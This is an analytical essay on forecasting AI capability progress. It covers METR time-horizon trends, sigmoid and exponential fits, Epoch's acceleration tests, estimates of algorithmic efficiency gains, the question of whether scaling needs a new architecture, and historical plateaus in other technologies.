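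Outsiders can sort progress by architecture only if developers reveal what they built, and the leading companies reveal very little. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described the model as a transformer and withheld its size and most other details. Ge and colleagues considered separating the effect of network architecture from other causes of progress, but found that too little was known about the leading models.

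Developers who let others download their models are more open about architecture. K3, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 are known to be hybrids, and M2 is known to use full attention, so architectures have been changing, at least among these models.

Almost none of the best models on record are open. Of the 15 on METR's list, 11 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI, and GPT-2, from 2019, is the only one whose weights the developer published. A company could have replaced its architecture at any point in that series without outsiders knowing, so they would have no way to connect a later speed-up or slowdown in progress with the change.

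### A forecast that progress would level off

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model. It models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In its original study, of March 2025, METR found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

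Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a slowdown fitted METR's data about as well as exponential growth did. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of the 15 models. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. METR had mentioned such a curve but put the inflection point far in the future. Ge's team estimated that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

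They also built a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here "base" is capability from pre-training and other training without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of a model's reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow sigmoids over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress had looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base capability was slowing, and progress would level off without another breakthrough.

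The statistical support for this is weak. Ge's team judged the curves by their average squared error on the same 15 models used to fit them. The error was 27 for the simple sigmoid, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But the sigmoid and the two-part model both have more adjustable constants than the exponential, and a curve with more constants usually fits past data better whether or not it forecasts well.

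They also measured the errors in raw time rather than on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for an early model whose time horizon is 2 minutes, and 165 minutes for a recent one whose time horizon is 150. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of five and the second by 10 percent. But the squared errors are 64 and 225, so the second counts more than three times as much. A curve fitted this way depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR had fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale, so Ge's comparison scored it on a measure it wasn't fitted to minimise.

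The eventual plateau comes from the equations, not the data. A sigmoid has a ceiling, so a product of sigmoids has one too. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for k technologies whose inflections are evenly spaced, with f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα). On a logarithmic scale, each technology adds nearly 1 to the growth rate before its inflection and nearly 0 afterward. The total growth rate therefore starts near k and falls to zero as the technologies mature one by one. Growth can never speed up in this simplified version, although it can in the version they fitted, for a while, when reasoning is introduced. Adding another technology would postpone the plateau, and METR's data don't show how many technologies to include.

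Ge and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of these problems. They say that the plateau is built into their model, that the comparison of errors isn't fair, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two parts multiply. They think continued exponential growth is plausible, and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

The data alone can't show early on whether progress is levelling off. If a sigmoid and an exponential start out together, then n doubling times after the sigmoid's inflection, the exponential is 1 + 2^n times as high as the sigmoid. Negative values of n are times before the inflection.

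| Time from the inflection, in doubling times | Exponential divided by sigmoid |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1.13 |
| −1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |

Recent time horizon estimates are too uncertain to reveal gaps like these quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, an observer relying on a single such measurement couldn't reject the exponential until a little more than two doubling times after the inflection. That is over a year if horizons double every seven months. Measuring several models together would shorten the wait.

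In this case the question was settled sooner, because horizons kept rising instead of levelling off. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so an inflection in June 2025 would imply a ceiling of only a few hours. Cotra notes that METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by January 2026, before Ge's paper appeared. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval is above five hours.

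The two-part forecast lasted longer. It stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with a task set that included new, longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Unless the new tasks badly distort the comparison, progress was therefore faster than the exponential that Ge's team had called too optimistic.

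Astral Codex Ten put the Wharton team's forecast first in a list of slowdowns that people had predicted too early, ahead of forecasts of solar installations and birth rates. The list was chosen to include only failures, so it has the same defect as a history of successful architectures and can't show how often a predicted slowdown arrives on time.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

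- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of maths problems;
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch built the two new indexes by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that it could compare models even when they had answered different questions.

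Eight curves were fitted to the data for each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date. Between them was a "reasoning split", with one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models.

Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. Epoch fitted every curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. They then checked whether leaving out a few data points would change which curve ranked first.

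Using separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For time horizons, that means a doubling time between a third and a half as long. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

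On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

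They also addressed some of the problems of a running maximum by preparing the data in four ways. The first version used only record-setting models. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, so its scores could fall. The third carried the best score forward day by day, and the fourth drew straight lines between records, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions. None included unreleased models.

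The study is strong evidence against the idea that progress had flattened by early 2026, but it wasn't designed to detect a coming plateau. None of the eight curves it fitted levels off, and five can only speed up or, at the limit, stay straight. The reasoning split and the line with one bend could have shown a recent slowdown, but neither did on the three main measures. A sigmoid that had not yet reached its inflection point would have looked much like the curves that fitted best.

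Forecasters also couldn't have used the reasoning split to predict the jump it describes, because it needs data from reasoning models and there were none before September 2024. That summer, they could have drawn only the older, slower line. The split doesn't show which change caused the acceleration either, because within the same few months developers began training models to reason, expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute per answer.

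Another possible cause of improvement is the tools attached to models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a longtime critic of claims for pure scaling, thinks much of the improvement in early 2026 came from these tools. A chart of scores can't show whether a gain came from such tools or from a better network.

### When the test itself changes

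METR's time-horizon measurements have remained useful for longer than most benchmarks because METR keeps adding harder tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so better models would soon have exceeded the range the tasks could measure. In January 2026 METR moved to an expanded set, Time Horizon 1.1. Within weeks models had nearly reached the limits of that set too, which is one reason the interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update.

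A change of tasks can distort the time horizon even though it is always in units of human time, because those human times may be wrong by a different amount for each set of tasks. If the times for a new set are too long by some factor, every horizon measured on it is too long by the same factor, and the chart jumps on the day METR switches although no model has improved. If the new times are too short, the chart shows a stall while models are still improving.

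Faisal reports that the human times in METR's latest set are mostly estimates rather than measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about four months of progress, so an error in the wrong direction could make four months of steady improvement look like a plateau.

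The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons because a constant factor cancels out when horizons are compared on the same tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changed their growth rate. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. This would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

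The best remedy is to run old models on the new tasks. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it did this only in part, leaving out every model from before 2023. To cover the gap, it joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new estimates for later models (METR, 2026). The combined trend had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This is reassuring about the long-run average, but less so about the recent speed-up, which falls at the end of the series, where new tasks and new models arrived together.

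Even on a fixed set of tasks, doubling the time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

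A model that improved at a steady rate would appear to improve quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, which someone watching the chart could mistake for the start of a plateau. This effect can't explain the recent acceleration, though, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and horizons have grown faster since then.

Random error matters more as the tasks get longer. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.64 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. If ten equally capable models each had an independent error of that size, the highest-scoring one would appear to have a horizon 2.7 times the true one. METR gives all models the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and the real effect is smaller. But a true plateau could still look like slow progress for a while.

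A plateau might also appear on some kinds of work but not others. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on their employees' real work. Faisal gives the resulting time horizons at an 80 percent success rate as about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

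METR has begun to include tasks that need judgment, but only a few so far. In one, models had to design a test of AI ability that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, so a chart of successes would have stayed at zero all year. But over that year, METR's rating of the best designs rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

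## What do long-range forecasts assume about the next architecture?

Nobody can fit a scaling law to an architecture that doesn't exist yet, but a forecast for 2035 may have to cover several. Forecasters usually handle this by converting each design improvement into an equivalent amount of compute. They estimate how fast such improvements have arrived in the past and assume the pace will continue, whatever the improvements turn out to be.

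### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, which is the compute multiplier for all improvements since a reference year taken together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs, using methods that need a third as much compute as the reference year's methods to reach the same result. The run's effective compute is 3×10^25 FLOPs.

An early estimate comes from image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, modelled performance as a function of

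e^(a·(year − 2012)) · compute^b

In this model, a developer can get a better result either by waiting for better methods or by using more compute. Waiting b·ln 2/a years improves the result as much as doubling the compute. The estimate for this wait is about nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and started from Hoffmann's formula for loss in terms of model size N and training tokens D. Then they replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication year Y:

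N_eff = N·e^(n·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d·(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is the reference year, and n and d are the rates of progress. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimated total gain between 2014 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. These totals are very sensitive to the rate. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years gives a gain of only about 7,400-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain requires halving every 7.5 months.

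Ho and colleagues used the same scaling exponents for every year and every architecture. This assumes that each improvement is equivalent to multiplying the budget by the same factor, whatever the budget's size. When they let the exponents change over time, the fits predicted left-out models almost as well. The historical data therefore don't show whether progress came from a steady stream of improvements that help equally at every scale or from a few that help more as models grow. Partly for this reason, the researchers were cautious about their estimate of the total gain. Nobody had directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain, and a recent innovation might do little for a small model.

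### One change counted every year

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from known innovations. They extended their measured scaling laws to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023, and arrived at a 3,360-fold gain. The table splits this gain into its parts. The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. For example, two successive 10-fold gains make a 100-fold gain, and each contributes half.

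| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers trained with Kaplan's split between model size and data | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| From Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| All the other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total, and both give larger gains at larger compute budgets. A developer who still had only 10^16 FLOPs would have gained about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives over the same time.

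This creates a problem for effective compute. With the exponents from Gundlach's experiment, the transformer's efficiency multiplier over the LSTM grows roughly as compute^0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the multiplier rises by about 70 percent a year even if nobody improves the algorithm. The same effect explains the 63 percent annual gain that Gundlach's team found when they compared mixtures of experts with LSTMs. In a statistical model where efficiency depends only on the date, this growth will appear as a steady series of new inventions, even though the yearly gain over ordinary transformers is zero.

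A forecaster who takes the scaling law of today's transformers and adds 63 percent a year for better algorithms therefore counts the gain from replacing LSTMs again every year. If nobody finds any new improvements, the estimate of effective compute is 11.5 times too high after five years. In that case, if physical compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, models reach the loss predicted for year five about 1.7 years late. If physical compute also stops growing, the forecast still adds 63 percent a year to effective compute, although the actual gain is zero. Gundlach and colleagues list the *AI 2027* scenario and the economic model GATE among the forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute.

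The two studies' estimates of the transformer's advantage differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated that it was equivalent to 6.6 times as much compute at 10^22 FLOPs, with an interval from 3.2 to 28, while Gundlach's figure at a similar budget is 352. Much of this gap probably comes from Ho's assumption of parallel curves, under which the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, estimated at 4.6 percent. Any advantage that grew with scale had to show up in another term of their formula, most likely the trend over time.

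But the figure of 352 extends the fitted curves about 100,000-fold, because Gundlach's LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOPs. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total if the gap between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller, but this doesn't test whether the curves stay straight. The accounting also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, and nobody knows what many of them did. I trust the direction of the correction to Ho's estimate much more than its size.

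### Better algorithms or better data?

Anson Ho, co-first author on the 2024 study, has since questioned its assumptions in an Epoch AI newsletter. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that their algorithms differ by nearly that much. One explanation is that a few changes became more valuable with scale, as Gundlach's team argue. The other is better training data.

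Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the gains come mostly from better training data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

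Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of model recipes and training text separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Switching both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the two gains.

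Every recipe in this experiment was a transformer, so the experiment compares better data with refinements to one architecture, not with a new architecture. The result may also depend on scale. Patel and Han think the newer recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible, through preventing instability and saving memory, which hardly shows at 10^19 FLOPs. Large models may also benefit less from careful data filtering because they have capacity to spare.

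*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, uses Gundlach's results to argue that Ho's 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact. It estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of 10. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about a 600th of the cost. The post divides this saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that the account is possible.

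The highest estimates are instead based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that this minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the levels are weighted. The estimates for single levels are very noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that this is a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

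| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the switch to transformers | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOPs | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
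| Anson Ho's later guess | All training, including after pre-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

A forecast of the best model in the world shouldn't use the catch-up rate. Distillation lets developers match an existing model with less compute, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

The source of the gains matters especially for forecasts of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. These forecasts often depend on a number r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated research can keep accelerating without more training compute. Ho notes that some published estimates of r assume efficiency grows threefold a year, so a faster rate would raise those estimates. But the estimates also attribute to research some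 gains that came from larger training runs. If most of the historical gain came from scaling up two discoveries, the true r is lower, although the discoveries themselves still came from research.

### Does progress need a new architecture?

Several prominent researchers think, for different reasons, that scaling alone isn't enough. Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. He thinks models are now so large that progress depends on research again, this time with big computers.

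Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects scaled-up language models to fall short of human-level AI. He wants machines that learn from little experience, as people do. One writer learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of the exact words or pixels. A second system would act, observe the consequences and use these predictions to plan. A robot running one version moved objects it had never seen.

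LeCun could be right even if every loss forecast for transformers is accurate, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text and still need far too much experience to learn a new skill. JEPA would also be hard to compare with transformers, because it doesn't assign probabilities to words and so has no comparable loss on held-out text. Researchers would have to measure its compute multiplier on tasks, and might get a different multiplier for each one.

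Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, argues in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express (*‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*) that developers can no longer get gains by making transformers bigger. Hooker thinks reinforcement learning and extra compute at the time of answering still produce gains, and cost much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that pre-training was still producing gains. Hooker replied that even so, nobody was likely to quadruple the size of their model within a year.

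The later fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss favours Amodei, though OpenAI hasn't said whether a new architecture contributed to it.

Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* also cites small models that outperform much larger, older ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This shows that size alone is a poor guide to ability. But both models are transformers, and a small model can make up for its size with more and better training text. The comparison is evidence that models are becoming more efficient, but it doesn't show that making the newer model larger wouldn't improve it.

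Those who expect scaling to continue rely mainly on its past success. The publication Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The most concrete threat is a shortage of data. Patel and Han warn that developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so far, and that pre-training could stall if synthetic text doesn't extend it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

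### Would a replacement arrive in time?

Forecasters can accept that transformers will reach a limit and still extrapolate the trend if they expect something else to take over. Scott Alexander defends this view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume at the same rate from where language models stopped.

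Ge and colleagues had argued the opposite three months earlier. In their view, METR's exponential forecast amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees that they will continue. Their own forecast of a slowdown failed, but that doesn't refute their argument that METR's forecast depends on future breakthroughs.

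Alexander's estimate of the timing uses *Lindy's law*, a rule for predicting how long something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far. It assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the thing's lifetime. Astral Codex Ten applies it to the scaling trend, which had lasted about seven years. If the trend ended within two more years, its total length would be less than nine years, and we would already be more than 7/9 of the way through. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. In general, the chance that a trend of age T ends within another t years is

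t / (T + t)

With T = 7, the chance reaches one half at t = 7, so the median is seven further years. Alexander at one point calls this what happens "on average", but the mean under this rule is infinite because very long durations remain too likely. The rule's 80 percent interval is also extremely wide, running from about nine months to 63 years.

The estimate depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have begun. Counting from the start of modern deep learning in 2012 lowers the chance that the trend will end within two years to about 12 percent. But Alexander says the count should start at the last change in the trend, and progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years was about 55 percent in May 2026. That change could be a slowdown or another acceleration.

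Alexander uses the same rule for the next architecture. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, and a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks advanced AI is far off because it needs a new architecture.

Lindy's law doesn't support the assumption that a successor will arrive before language-model scaling ends. Suppose the law applies independently to scaling, which is seven years old, and to the wait for a successor to the transformer, which has lasted nine years. The probability that scaling ends first is then about 54 percent. If scaling ended after seven more years and no successor had arrived, the wait would have reached 16 years, and the median remaining wait would be another 16.

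Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on the two events being linked. He argues that they are, because companies have little reason to pursue alternatives while language models still improve, and would turn to them quickly if that stopped. He also argues that a new design could skip the scaling up that took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because companies already own the computers.

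Reasoning models are one fairly good example from the history of AI. They kept the public record rising while pre-training seemed to stall, although they changed the training method rather than the architecture. The switch from LSTMs to transformers did change the architecture, but it didn't follow a plateau, since LSTMs were still improving with compute in Gundlach's experiment.

How quickly companies could find a successor to the transformer depends on how much compute each test needs. Trying 100 candidates at 10^21 FLOPs each takes 10^23 FLOPs, or 1 percent of a large modern training run. If a candidate's advantage appears only at 10^23 FLOPs, the same search takes 10^25 FLOPs, as much as the large run itself. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some useful innovations may look modest or even harmful at small scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that look good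 in small models but fail in large ones. Companies could plausibly find a successor in a few months if small tests are reliable, but finding good settings for the transformer took years.

Progress could also resume much faster than before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a future type of AI that needs very little compute to reach human-level ability. If so, extrapolating the old rate would badly underestimate progress after the change.

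### Plateaus in other technologies

Other technologies have often stopped improving for much longer than a few months. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 long records of performance and identifies 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average. The technologies were therefore stalled for a little under half the time. The record bridge span did not increase for 45 years from 1937, and the record structure height did not increase for 46 years from 1963.

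Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but then the record didn't move for 19 years. This is a useful warning for AI because the technology that produced the fast growth also stalled, with no successor ready.

These averages are rough. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and its count of 18 appears to include two periods in which particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. Several plateaus overlap with the Second World War, when research priorities changed, so they are weak evidence about technical limits. Others were still going on when the data ended and may have lasted longer than recorded. The shortest plateau is five years, so a replacement that took a few months wouldn't appear. The list shows that long gaps are common in technology, but we can't tell from it what share of replacements cause one.

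One explanation AI Impacts considers resembles Alexander's account. Engineers improve a basic design until they reach its best version, and progress restarts when someone introduces another design, though the explanation does not imply that the next design will arrive on time.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), which used more systematic methods, also found irregular progress. It followed 25 technologies in six markets and compared smooth curves, including exponential growth and several S-curves, with a model in which performance jumps, stays level for a while and jumps again. This step-and-wait model predicted better than the smooth curves. Moore's law and Kryder's law, its equivalent for magnetic storage, didn't hold for every technology even within a single market.

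The study found that more recent technologies improved faster, but that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. AI architectures are both recent and numerous, so the two findings suggest opposite conclusions about how quickly they will improve. The markets in the study are also very different from AI research, so neither finding supports a numerical forecast.

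A stalled technology can sometimes start improving again instead of being replaced. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. If transformers stalled and another architecture overtook them, they might also retake the lead later.

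In other cases, a successor is possible but nobody pays to develop it. This happened with the airspeed record, Alexander's own example of one technology replacing another. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there wasn't enough economic or political demand to develop anything faster. AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue, but their budgets depend on investors who expect progress. If progress stalled long enough to change those expectations, companies could lose the funding for the large experiments needed to restart it.
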